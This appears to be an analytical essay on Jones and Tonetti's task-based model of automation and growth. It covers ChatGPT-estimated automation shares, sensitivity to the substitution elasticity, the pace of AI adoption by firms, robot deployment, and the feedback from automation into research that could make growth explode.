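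For the motor vehicle industry, the first of two stages was to have the tool list 100 essential tasks, such as assembling engines, attaching tires and managing the factory. (The number is 150 in the paper's description of the method.) Each task had to be something that people could do in principle and that carmakers did in 1950 and still do today. The instructions explicitly included tasks that are now fully mechanized, such as exterior painting, because leaving them out would hide past automation.

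They then uploaded the list to the tool and asked how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals from 1957 to 2017. The tool could answer with a fraction, such as 35 percent. It had to rely on reputable sources about the industry and avoid economic models of growth, which reduced the risk that it would repeat what economists had assumed. The automated share is the unweighted average across tasks.

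For private business as a whole, the results and the automation rates they imply are:

| Year | Automated share of tasks | Automation rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33 percent | |
| 1975 | 55 percent | 1.6 percent a year |
| 2000 | 72 percent | 1.9 percent a year |
| 2023 | 81 percent | 1.7 percent a year |

The automated share of tasks rose by 22 percentage points in the first 25 years and by only 9 in the last 23. The rise slowed because fewer human tasks were left to automate, while the automation rate, measured as a share of those remaining tasks, barely changed. Industries differ more than the two periods do. By 2017, machines did more than 85 percent of tasks in computer manufacturing but only about half in retail trade.

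These figures look more precise than they are. The published instructions for motor vehicles refer to the fraction of "farms" that had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agriculture prompt. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti warned that the ChatGPT estimates were the "weak link" of their results. Their January slides mention Google's Gemini as a second source, and by March they were planning to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary.

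Running the tool repeatedly would show whether it is consistent, but it could still be wrong in the same direction every time. A better test would be to have historians independently grade a sample of the same tasks.

The plain average also makes the automated share depend on how finely the tool divides the work. Suppose the tool had split each of the 19 tasks out of 100 that people still do into two. The same history would then give an automated share of 28 percent in 1950 and 68 percent in 2023, and an automation rate of 1.1 percent instead of 1.7. The lower bound on the private-business gap would be about 1.1 instead of 3.6. This bound would still be valid, because the tasks that machines took over would now be large compared with the ones left to people, but it would be much less informative about how fast machines improved.

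Another limitation is that the data end between 2017 and 2023. Bayesian Investor raises this objection, arguing that AI became general-purpose about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learn from one task to another. The measured automation rate therefore contains almost no information about recent AI. This is a problem for predicting the future from the rate, but not for explaining growth since 1950.

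### Freezing automation in 1950

To measure how much automation has mattered, Jones and Tonetti imagine that after 1950 machines took over no tasks beyond the third of tasks they already did. Machines, people and everything else still improved at their historical rates.

With automation frozen, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. TFP would have risen by about 12 percent at most, whereas actual growth of 1.2 percent a year multiplied it by about 2.4.

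The loss occurs because, as machines get better at the same tasks, those tasks become so cheap that the capital share falls to nearly zero. The productivity gap then adds almost nothing to growth. Even infinitely productive machines would have given a one-time gain of only 20 percent, by the formula for infinite productivity with an income share of 35 percent and a σ of 0.3.

The losses in individual industries are smaller:

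| Sector | Automation frozen in | TFP growth lost, points a year | Share of TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.0 | 87 percent |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 0.9 | 28 percent |
| Computers | 1987 | 2.5 | 20 percent |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.0 | 57 percent |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 0.8 | 50 percent |
| Software | 1987 | 0.9 | 50 percent |

Four of the industries have data only from 1987, so their losses build up over 30 years instead of 73. The computer industry loses the most growth in absolute terms, but the loss is small relative to its exceptionally fast growth. Agriculture loses little even though its freeze also begins in 1950. Capital earned about 65 percent of farm income by 2021, so capital's share takes longer to shrink, and farming has the smallest productivity gap of the six sectors.

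The experiment assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines and people at the same rates, but Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted. If machines could never take over new tasks, engineers might have worked harder on helping people do theirs, which would make the loss smaller than 87 percent. They might also have had less reason to improve machines, which would make the loss larger. The 87 percent figure is best understood as measuring how much the observed improvement in machines depended on having new tasks to apply it to.

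### How much the results depend on σ and the automation rate

The gap depends on σ and the automation rate through a single term, x/(1−σ). Jones and Tonetti recalculate their lower bounds on the gap, in percent a year, for two other values of σ and for an automation rate half as high as ChatGPT's estimate:

| Sector | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
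| Private business | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Computers | 14.1 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 7.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Retail trade | 12.1 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Software | 7.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | −1.0 |

The minimum gap fell from about 5 points in the January 2026 slides to 3 in the March draft. Both use the same automation rates, so the drop comes from the lower σ, as the σ = 0.5 column shows. With the σ of 0.2 that Bayesian Investor reports, the same automation rate would give a private-business gap of about 2.8 points.

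The share of private-business growth lost by freezing automation varies just as much, from 57 percent at a σ of 0.1 to 134 percent at 0.5. A loss above 100 percent means TFP would have fallen without new automation.

That result is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt high values of σ. At a σ of 0.5, the baseline for private business is at most −0.9 percent a year, so changes in people's ability at their tasks and everything else in the baseline would together have roughly halved productivity since 1950. In the January slides, a σ of 0.75 gives a baseline of −4.3 percent a year, which would have cut productivity by more than 95 percent over the same period. If ChatGPT's automation rate is right, σ is probably no higher than about 0.3. Estimates of substitution between capital and labor allow values up to 0.7, so the accounting narrows the range considerably.

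But a lower automation rate would remove this objection. At a σ of 0.5, halving the rate raises the private-business baseline to a believable 0.7 percent. The accounting can therefore rule out combinations of a high σ and fast automation, but it can't determine either one alone.

The last column of the table weakens the paper's main historical claim the most. With half the automation rate, the private-business gap is at least 0.1 points, so the data can be explained without machines having improved noticeably faster than people. Each 0.1-point change in the automation rate moves the gap by about 0.4 points. Jones and Tonetti call this one of their two most conservative cases, but they mainly discuss the other, in which σ is 0.1 and the gap is still 2.2 points.

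If ChatGPT was right that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, but they did 64 percent in 2023 instead of 81, the rate is half as high. An error of that size wouldn't be absurd. A smaller one would also matter, since a true share of 76 percent in 2023 would lower the gap to about 2.3.

The same column also shows how the gap changes if the assumption about labor costs is wrong. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labor as the average human task, automation would have freed half as much labor, which would change the gap exactly as much as halving the automation rate. The result that machines improved at least 3 points a year faster than people therefore depends on both ChatGPT's history and Moravec's paradox being roughly right.

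The ranking of sectors changes less across these settings than the levels do. In every column, the computer industry has a much larger gap than private business as a whole, so the Moore's-Law scenario would always describe faster progress than the continuation scenario.

### Other readings of the same growth

Work that doesn't rely on ChatGPT provides some support for the general story. Capital-augmenting growth, the counterpart for machines of labor-augmenting growth, has averaged −1.0 percent a year in private business since 1950. Taken at face value, this means that capital has been getting worse, which seems strange for a period that includes the whole history of the commercial computer.

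Alwyn Young first documented the pattern in detail for the United States in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity* (2025) and suggested that a task-based model might explain it. In Jones and Tonetti's version, automation spreads the same capital over more tasks, so each task gets less. This lowers capital-augmenting growth even while individual machines improve. Jones and Tonetti confirm Young's result using value added, which is output minus the cost of materials and other inputs bought from other firms, whereas Young used total output.

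The evidence is consistent with automation, but it doesn't establish how fast machines improved. Capital-augmenting growth was negative in retail trade and software, slightly positive in motor vehicles, and positive in agriculture and computers. Worsening misallocation would lower this growth, as automation would.

Coey considers the accounting of past growth very reasonable but questions the assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. People often work with AI, and a task that needs both is hard to classify as human or machine work. If better machines also make people more productive at the tasks they keep, some of the growth that the equation attributes to people would be due to machines. This would matter most for future growth, since the simulations assume that people improve at only 0.5 percent a year however good their tools become.

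Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu's *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024) poses a more direct challenge by giving a different history of machines. As Jones and Tonetti describe it, the paper assumes that people's productivity at each task is constant and that productivity grows only through automation and better machines. It then uses industry data to estimate both the automated share and the average productivity of machines at their tasks. It finds that machine productivity in manufacturing has hardly grown since 1960.

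The two papers make different assumptions and cover different parts of the economy, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But the disagreement shows how much the results depend on what happens when a task switches from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti's appendix includes a simplified case in which machines are equally good at every task they can do, and are cheaper than people as soon as they can do it. In that case, a firm saves money as soon as it automates, and the switch itself raises TFP.

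In this simplified case, applied to the private business sector with the same automated shares and a σ of 0.3, machines improve by only about 0.8 percent a year. Switching tasks to machines contributes about 1.0 of the 1.2 points of annual TFP growth, instead of nothing. Automation still accounts for most of the growth, but the gain comes when machines take over a task rather than in the decades afterward.

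The income data don't clearly show whether firms save money as soon as they switch a task from people to machines. In 2023, people did an estimated 19 percent of tasks and received 58 percent of income, while machines did the other 81 percent of tasks and accounted for 42 percent of income. The average human task therefore cost about six times as much as the average machine task. If firms save nothing when they switch, a newly automated task must cost at least six times as much as the average task that machines already do. That is possible, because a machine may be expensive at first and become cheaper over many years, but firms may also save a good deal immediately.

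Studies that compare automated firms with similar non-automated ones usually measure the immediate saving and the later improvement together. Separating the two would help predict how soon AI's gains will appear. If most of the gain comes well after a firm automates, even a rapid wave of automation will take years to produce it. If much of the gain is immediate, the timing depends mainly on how quickly AI can take over new tasks.

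## How long the last tasks take to automate

Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of the tasks in US private business in 2023. How soon AI raises growth depends heavily on how long those tasks take to automate, especially the last few percent. At the pace of the past 70 years, automating all of them would take well over a century. The simulations assume that the pace will rise, and some critics expect robots to be able to do nearly all of the remaining work by around 2030.

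### Three dates for each task

A machine may be able to do a task long before it is cheaper than a person, and it may be cheaper long before firms have reorganized to use it. These three dates (capability, cost and adoption) can be decades apart.

Driving is a good example. In 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none got farther than about seven miles. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. City streets were much harder, and Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public only in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. A robotaxi company also has to match the cost of a human driver while paying for sensors, depots and remote support staff. Then it has to get permission and build a fleet in each city. In his May 2026 slides, more than 20 years after the 2005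 race, Jones uses self-driving cars as his example of slow change.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch to machines at the cost date. The model includes the capability date only as an extreme case, in which a machine's productivity at a task is zero and its cost is therefore infinite. It has no adoption date, because firms can move capital and workers between tasks instantly and at no expense.

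This omission matters less than it seems to for the continuation scenario, because the historical estimates follow adoption. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to take into account what fraction of producers had automated each task. If firms took 20 years to install a machine that was already cheaper, the calibration treats the machine as having improved slowly. The measured rate of 1.7 percent a year therefore already includes the usual past delays, and subtracting more time for them would count them twice. The missing date would matter if AI spreads unusually quickly or slowly, or if machines improve so fast that reorganizing firms becomes the slowest step.

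### The arithmetic of decay

Suppose machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. Starting from 19 percent in 2023, the human share after t years is

$$1-\beta = 0.19\,e^{-xt}$$

The table gives the time this takes at two historical automation rates, 1.7 percent for private business and 4.2 percent for the computer industry.

| Human share of tasks | Years at 1.7 percent | Years at 4.2 percent |
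|---|---|---|
| 9.5 percent (half of today's) | 41 | 17 |
| 5 percent | 79 | 32 |
| 1 percent | 173 | 70 |
| 0.1 percent | 309 | 125 |

The share of tasks that people do would fall to 1 percent in 2196 at the private-business rate and in 2093 at the computer industry's rate. Reaching 1 percent by 2040 would take a rate of about 17 percent a year, ten times the private-business rate.

The last tasks take a long time to automate because each year's automation covers only a fraction of the tasks that remain. This delay would hardly matter if the last few tasks were unimportant, but when tasks are weak links, automating the last few is worth as much as automating the earlier ones. Halving the number of human tasks doubles the labor available for each one that remains. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, this raises output as much as making every worker about 2.7 times as productive (2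 raised to the power 1/0.7), whether the human share of tasks falls from 50 to 25 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. As long as labor's share of income holds steady, income per person rises by the same factor.

So at a constant automation rate, this source of growth is also constant. For growth to accelerate, machines have to automate the remaining tasks at a rising rate. In the simulations, the rate starts near its historical value and rises over time because growth funds more research and more capital per worker.

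### The curve of machine advantage

The model lines tasks up in order, from the one at which machines have the greatest advantage over people to the one at which they have the least. If i is a task's position in the line, from 0 to 1, the productivity of machines relative to people is

$$\frac{\psi_{ki}}{\psi_{\ell i}} = Q^{\theta} f(i), \qquad f(i)=\frac{(1-i)^{\mu}}{1+\mu_0(1-i)^{\mu}}+\bar f$$

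Q is the economy's stock of ideas, and θ measures how much more new ideas help machines than people. As Q grows, the whole curve rises. Firms automate every task where the curve is above r/w, the cost of a unit of capital divided by the cost of a unit of labor. As the economy gets richer, wages rise relative to the cost of capital, which lowers this threshold. Both changes move the boundary between machine tasks and human tasks along the line.

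The speed of automation depends on μ, which sets how steeply the curve falls toward the last tasks. Once the capital share is steady, the automation rate is the productivity gap plus the growth of capital per worker, all divided by μ. Since μ is about 3.9, each extra point in the gap adds about a quarter of a point to the automation rate. (The March draft's table lists μ as 3.46 and μ₀ as 3.93, but the long-run capital share that Jones and Tonetti derive from μ is right only if the two values are swapped.) The Moore's-Law scenario widens the gap from 3.6 to 9.5 points, which adds about 1.5 points to the rate. Faster growth in capital accounts for most of the remaining rise to 4 percent, the rate at which that scenario begins.

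The last parameter, f̄, is the height of the curve at the very last task, and it determines how the story ends.

If f̄ is positive, machines have at least some ability at every task. A machine might need a thousand times as much capital as a person's work is worth today, but ideas keep improving it and wages keep rising, so at some finite date it becomes cheaper even for the last task, and automation is complete. Output then depends on capital alone, and the economy can make more capital. Suppose a fully automated economy produces 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, reinvests 20 percent of that output, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear. Its capital grows by 3 percent a year. If machines become twice as productive, growth rises to 11 percent, and another doubling raises it to 27 percent. Research expands along with output and speeds this up further, so in the simulations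 income becomes infinite at a finite date. The capital share goes to 100 percent.

If f̄ is negative, the curve reaches zero before the end of the line, and people keep the tasks beyond that point forever. In this case of incomplete automation, Jones and Tonetti assume that people keep 3 percent of tasks. Machines eventually do the rest so cheaply that only the human tasks limit output. Output per person then grows no faster than people improve at those tasks. At the assumed 0.5 percent a year, that is a quarter of the growth rate Americans are used to. Although machines do 97 percent of the tasks, the share of income going to their owners falls toward zero, because what machines make is too plentiful to be worth much.

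When f̄ is exactly zero, every task except the very last is eventually automated, and the share of tasks people do shrinks toward zero without reaching it. In this vanishing-labor case, which Jones and Tonetti use as their baseline, the capital share settles at around 36 percent, close to its historical average. Growth may explode or settle at a steady rate, depending on how strongly automation and research reinforce each other.

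If some tasks are never automated, capital's share of income depends on how hard it is to substitute one task for another. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, people also keep some essential physical work forever, but the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work is one. Labor's share of income then settles at a constant, one half in the paper's example, instead of rising to 100 percent.

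### Why the record cannot pick an ending

The data behind the curve cover only the first 81 percent of the line, the part machines have already passed. The endings differ in the last 3 percent, which these data don't cover.

The data cannot distinguish an ending in which labor vanishes from one in which people keep 3 percent of tasks. Because the curve is so steep, moving from the first ending to the second changes machines' relative productivity at the 81 percent mark by less than 0.2 percent. ChatGPT's estimates of the automated share could easily be wrong by several percentage points, and even perfect official statistics would not be precise enough to detect the difference.

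More years of the same data wouldn't help much until few tasks were left to automate. At a constant 1.7 percent a year, the human share would reach 3 percent in about 2132. Earlier evidence would have to come from outside the growth statistics, so choosing an ending means judging what robots can do in ordinary homes, what the law allows, whether customers accept a machine in place of a person, and other such factors.

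### How long past adoption took

History suggests that firms take a long time to get the full benefit of a new general technology, even after it works and is cheap. According to Inference Magazine, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US economy until 1920. Electricity's largest effects on productivity took about 40 years to appear.

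The economic historian Paul David explained this delay in a 1990 paper on dynamos and computers. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced only the steam engine with a big electric motor, which saved little besides some fuel. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This usually meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still ran well. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery at the end of the 1890s, and the surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

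Computers followed a similar timetable. Intel released the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but the productivity boom that Solow had found missing began only around 1995. Households adopted new technology no faster than firms did. Inference Magazine reports that electric lighting and personal computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households. Steam was slower still and had a smaller effect. It raised productivity by 0.2 percent a year for 20 years in the mid-19th century, then by 0.38 percent a year for another 20, or about 12 percent in total.

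Part of the delay is in the statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first dips and later overshoots. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on training, new software and new ways of working, and national accounts do not count most of this spending as investment. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves five of them from production to redesigning its workflow. Its measured output falls by about 5 percent with the same workforce, so it looks less productive while it builds something valuable. Years later the new workflow raises output, and the statistics show a gain with no matching investment. They estimate that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by about 16 percent.

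If AI follows this pattern, GDP will understate its benefits in the years when firms are reorganizing most. Weak productivity figures in the late 2020s would then be poor evidence of whether AI is working, since a useful technology and a useless one would both produce the same dip.

A delay in adoption matters more when machines improve faster. Suppose firms always adopt a machine ten years after it becomes cheaper than people. If machines become cheaper than people for 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the human share of tasks at any date is about 19 percent larger than it would be without the delay. If the rate is 17 percent, the human share is more than five times as large. Slow adoption therefore changes the continuation scenario only slightly, but it is a major objection to forecasts in which AI becomes able to do almost everything within a few years.

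### How quickly firms are adopting AI

AI is spreading faster than electricity or personal computers did, although estimates of how many firms use it vary widely. The most representative US figures come from a Census Bureau survey sent to businesses every two weeks. In *AI and Employment* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok reports that the share of firms saying they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025.

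The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. On that wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to a running table in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. The wording changed again after that, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Simon Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The share was 25.0 percent at the start of November, so the new wording seems to have had little effect.

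An increase of 7.3 points in less than 11 months is about 8 points a year. At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI by the end of 2029, seven years after the release of ChatGPT. This is only an extrapolation, and the comparison with households that took 30 years to get electric light is loose. But firms' own short-term expectations have been fairly accurate. According to the Census paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and the expected figure six months later was 22 percent. In the late July survey, the actual figure was 21.8 percent.

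AI use is much more common at larger firms. In the six surveys up to early October, it averaged 40.7 percent among firms with 250 or more employees and between 21 and 24 percent among those with fewer than 50, by Willison's calculations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by employment, which raises the share using AI at the turn of the year from 18 to 32 percent. The weighted share is better for predicting GDP because large firms account for much more of it.

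Other measures are higher, mostly because they measure something different. Ramp, a corporate card company, found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026, according to the investor Nathan Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. However, Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features inside other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Workers may also use AI without their firm reporting it. Jeffrey Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Census figure of about 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey in which 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

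None of these figures measures the automation of tasks, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot to edit an email. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the input the model requires. It reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

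The Census answers on jobs are similar. Tabarrok notes that 95.7 percent of firms in the survey's supplement for November 2025 to February 2026 said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. These results would fit either the early part of a J-curve or a technology with modest effects.

The executives expect more from the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. The productivity gain works out to a little under half a percentage point a year, which is very far from a growth explosion but would be large compared with most past technologies. Steam took 20 years to contribute as much as 0.38 points.

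### Whether general-purpose AI breaks the pattern

All the historical rates come from machines that each did a narrow range of tasks. A combine harvester can't weld, and engineers who automated welding had to start again for painting. If each task needs its own invention, it makes sense that machines take over the remaining tasks a few percent at a time. General-purpose AI may not work that way, because one system can learn many tasks, and what it learns on one often helps with the next.

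The blogger who predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 made this case against Jones and Tonetti in July 2026. The argument starts from the research organization METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people, has grown rapidly and fairly regularly. The blogger expects physical work to follow the same pattern, because robot software can now learn in much the same way and mainly needs more computing power and data. What remains is mostly ordinary hardware engineering, so the blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labor by around 2030.

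In the model, general-purpose AI would raise the curve of machine advantage for many tasks at once and flatten it. A flatter curve has a lower μ. The automation rate is inversely proportional to μ, so halving μ would double the rate even if machines improved no faster than before. The data, which end in 2023 at the latest, can't rule this out.

For cognitive work, the objection looks largely right. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jones's slides cite an earlier system, Claude Opus 4.5, that scored higher than any human on a two-hour coding exam from its developer, Anthropic. The same models also draft contracts, analyze data and answer customers, so AI has become capable of many cognitive tasks at about the same time.

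Coey suggests adding these systems to the model as digital workers, a third input beside capital and labor. Firms could add more digital workers by investing in AI, while the human workforce grows by about 1 percent a year in the simulations. This would relieve the shortage of labor directly, but only at tasks that digital workers can do.

If half of the remaining human tasks were cognitive and AI took over all of them by 2035, the human share would halve in 12 years instead of 41. That is an automation rate of 5.8 percent a year, faster than in the computer industry. After that, the pace would depend on physical work and tasks that involve dealing with people in person. The true split of the remaining tasks is unknown, since Jones and Tonetti's draft doesn't report one.

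The evidence on physical work is more mixed. Laboratory robots have learned from human demonstrations to tie shoelaces and fold laundry, tasks that engineers would once have found almost impossible to program, which supports the claim that the learning methods carry over to physical work. But tying a shoe on a table most of the time is much easier than working unsupervised in a stranger's house. The history of self-driving cars suggests that getting from one to the other could be slow. Developers spent most of the years after 2005 on rare situations such as roadworks and confused pedestrians, even though driving is a single task on public roads with marked lanes.

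In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, physical tasks need ten million times as much computing power per hour of human work as cognitive ones, and the supply of computing power grows by 22 percent a year. Machines can then take over all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92 years.

The 92-year estimate for automating physical work deserves little weight. The paper puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations, apparently per second, but the example uses the same number as a yearly total. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so correcting this would cut the estimate to about six years, and cognitive work would already be automatable. The example also covers only about half a million workers, and a realistic workforce would add back a couple of decades. The result is too sensitive to these inputs to determine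 whether robots will arrive in 2030 or 2060. It also leaves out the motors, hands and batteries that robots need however much computing power they have.

### The stubborn tasks

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades: looking after a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a building during renovation, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal, and playing professional sports. The blogger expects that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these the economy needs for growth.

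The examples are hard to automate for different reasons. Rewiring an old house is hard mainly because it takes skills that machines lack. An electrician has to work out what earlier owners did behind the walls, reach into spaces that weren't designed for access, and avoid mistakes that could start a fire years later. Every job is different, which used to make the work nearly impossible to automate but is less of an obstacle for a system that learns from thousands of buildings. If general-purpose robots become dexterous and reliable enough, there is no obvious reason why rewiring would take much longer to automate, although building codes and insurers may delay adoption.

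Dementia care combines physical help with reassurance. A robot could lift a patient or notice a fall, perhaps sooner than a person would. But a machine may frighten a confused patient, and the family may want a person there even if the machine is better at every measurable part of the job. Firms could split the task, with machines watching over many patients and a few nurses going where they are needed. People would then still do some of the work, but much less than before. The model can represent this as human productivity at the task growing much faster than the assumed 0.5 percent a year.

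AI can already do much of the preparation for a business deal, but closing it may still require a person with the authority to commit the company, and trust between two people who have dealt with each other before. Kindergartens also depend on trust, and on laws about who may supervise small children. In both cases, a capable machine could exist for years before anyone allowed it to do the whole task.

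Predictions that AI will soon replace a profession have been wrong before. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. The case shows how easily people can turn a forecast about one task into a forecast about a whole job. It doesn't show that general-purpose AI will disappoint in the same way, because the systems of 2016 were much narrower than those of 2026.

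Even if a robot as capable as a typical worker went on sale in 2030, manufacturers would still have to build enough of them. Suppose that 80 million Americans, about half the workforce, do mainly physical work, and that one robot running day and night replaces three of them. The country would need about 27 million robots. If factories made 100,000 in 2030 and doubled their output every year, they would reach that total in 2038, when they would be making more than twice as many robots a year as the United States now makes cars and trucks. If output grew 50 percent a year instead, they would reach it in 2042.

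These assumptions are generous because they allow no time for employers to redesign work or for regulators to approve the changes. They still put the near-complete automation of physical work about ten years after the first capable robot. At the historical rate, the human share would take 173 years to fall to 1 percent.

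## The feedback from automation to research

The historical rate is only a starting point, because automation also speeds up the research that produces better machines. In the model Jones and Tonetti use to project growth, the economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which yields ideas that make machines better at their tasks. Machines then become the cheaper option for more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending.

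The economy buys research with ordinary output, so a dollar of research uses the same mix of tasks as a dollar of cars or haircuts. When machines do 81 percent of the tasks in production, they also do 81 percent of the tasks in research. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it means AI can never automate research ahead of the rest of the economy. Models without this restriction can give much faster growth.

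### The idea equation

The flow of new ideas is

$$\dot Q = \bar q\, R^{\lambda} Q^{\phi}$$

where Q is the stock of ideas, Q̇ is the yearly addition to it, R is research spending and q̄ is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how well research scales. Jones and Tonetti set it to 1, so doubling research spending doubles the flow of new ideas. A lower value would mean that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

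The exponent ϕ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. When it is negative, earlier discoveries make later ones harder. Jones and Tonetti use −2, taken from the 2020 paper that found ideas getting harder to find. At that value, once the stock of ideas has doubled, the same research spending produces a quarter as many new ones. Because the stock is also twice as large, its growth rate falls to an eighth of what it was. To keep the stock growing at a steady rate, research spending has to grow three times as fast as the stock does.

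At the start of the continuation scenario, total output grows by about 3 percent a year, with 2 points from income per person and 1 from population. Research spending grows at the same rate, which supports 1 percent annual growth in ideas. Each 1 percent increase in ideas makes machines 4.13 percent more productive (θ_k) and people 0.5 percent more productive (θ_ℓ), which reproduces the measured gap of 3.6 percent a year between machine and human productivity growth. The Moore's-Law scenario raises θ_k to 9.96 to match the computer industry's gap of 9.5 percent and changes almost nothing else.

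### Feedback strength

Whether growth explodes or settles down depends on the feedback strength

$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_\ell + \frac{s}{1-s}\,\theta_k\right)$$

where s is the long-run capital share, about 0.36. The formula applies to the vanishing-labor case, where people's share of tasks approaches zero.

If output in the continuation scenario rises by 1 percent, research spending also rises by 1 percent, and the stock of ideas eventually becomes a third of a percent larger, since λ/(1−ϕ) is 1/3. That makes people 0.17 percent more productive and machines 1.38 percent more productive.

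Capital's share of income, s, is 36 percent, so a 1 percent improvement in machines raises output by 0.36 percent at first. Firms invest part of the extra output in more capital, which raises output again, and the total effect comes to s/(1−s), or 0.57 percent. The 1.38 percent improvement in machines therefore adds 0.79 percent to output. The improvement in people adds another 0.17 percent once capital has adjusted. Φ, the further increase that follows from the original 1 percent, is therefore 0.95 (allowing for rounding).

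That 0.95 percent sets off another round of 0.90 percent, then one of 0.86 percent, and so on. Because the rounds shrink, they add up to a finite total. In the Moore's-Law scenario, the same calculation gives a Φ of 2.06, so each round is about twice as large as the one before, and growth explodes. Both results require automation to continue, because the capital share would otherwise fall.

When Φ is below one, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate,

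$$g_y = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

where n is population growth. With a Φ of 0.95 and a population that grows by 1 percent a year, this is 19 percent a year, enough to double income in less than four years instead of 35. Population matters because more people produce more output, which pays for more research. If the population grew by half a percent a year, the long-run rate would be 9.5 percent. If it stopped growing, the rate would be zero. The economy also approaches 19 percent extremely slowly, with growth still at only 2.5 percent in 2075.

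### A rough date for the explosion

For a Φ above one, Jones and Tonetti get a rough explosion date from a simplified version of the model. They replace the whole economy with one quantity, X, that grows at the rate gX^(Φ−1). The larger X becomes, the faster it grows. Starting from X = 1, it becomes infinite after

$$t_\infty = \frac{1}{(\Phi-1)\,g}$$

years, where g is the initial growth rate. The Moore's-Law scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent, so the answer is 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 22.5 years, which the March draft prints as 23. In the full simulation, which starts in 2020, the explosion takes about 40 years.

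Jones and Tonetti attribute the slowness of the explosion to weak links. They warn that the formula is rough because the full model has two growing stocks, ideas and capital. Both take time to build up. If research spending began to grow by 5.2 percent a year instead of 3 percent, as it does at the start of this scenario, idea growth would eventually rise from 1 percent to 1.7 percent, but getting halfway there would take about 19 years.

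Under the formula, an economy only slightly above the threshold would take centuries to explode. With a Φ of 1.1 and initial growth of 2 percent, income would become infinite after 500 years.

### How close the continuation scenario is to the threshold

Φ is 0.95 in the continuation scenario, so small changes in the inputs could push it above the threshold of one. For example, the printed value of μ, the steepness of the machine-advantage curve, is 3.46, which appears to be a misprint. Using that value raises the long-run capital share, 1/(μ(1−σ)), from 0.36 to 0.41 and Φ to about 1.13.

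Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that connects Φ to the historical measurements:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_\ell + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

Here g_ℓ is the 0.5 percent yearly improvement in people, x is the initial automation rate, σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks, and g_Y is the 3 percent growth of total output. Holding the other inputs fixed, different values of σ and x give these results:

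| σ | Automation rate | Φ | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 percent | 0.80 | 4 percent |
| 0.2 | 1.7 percent | 0.88 | 7 percent |
| 0.3 | 1.7 percent | 0.98 | 41 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.7 percent | 1.30 | Explosive |
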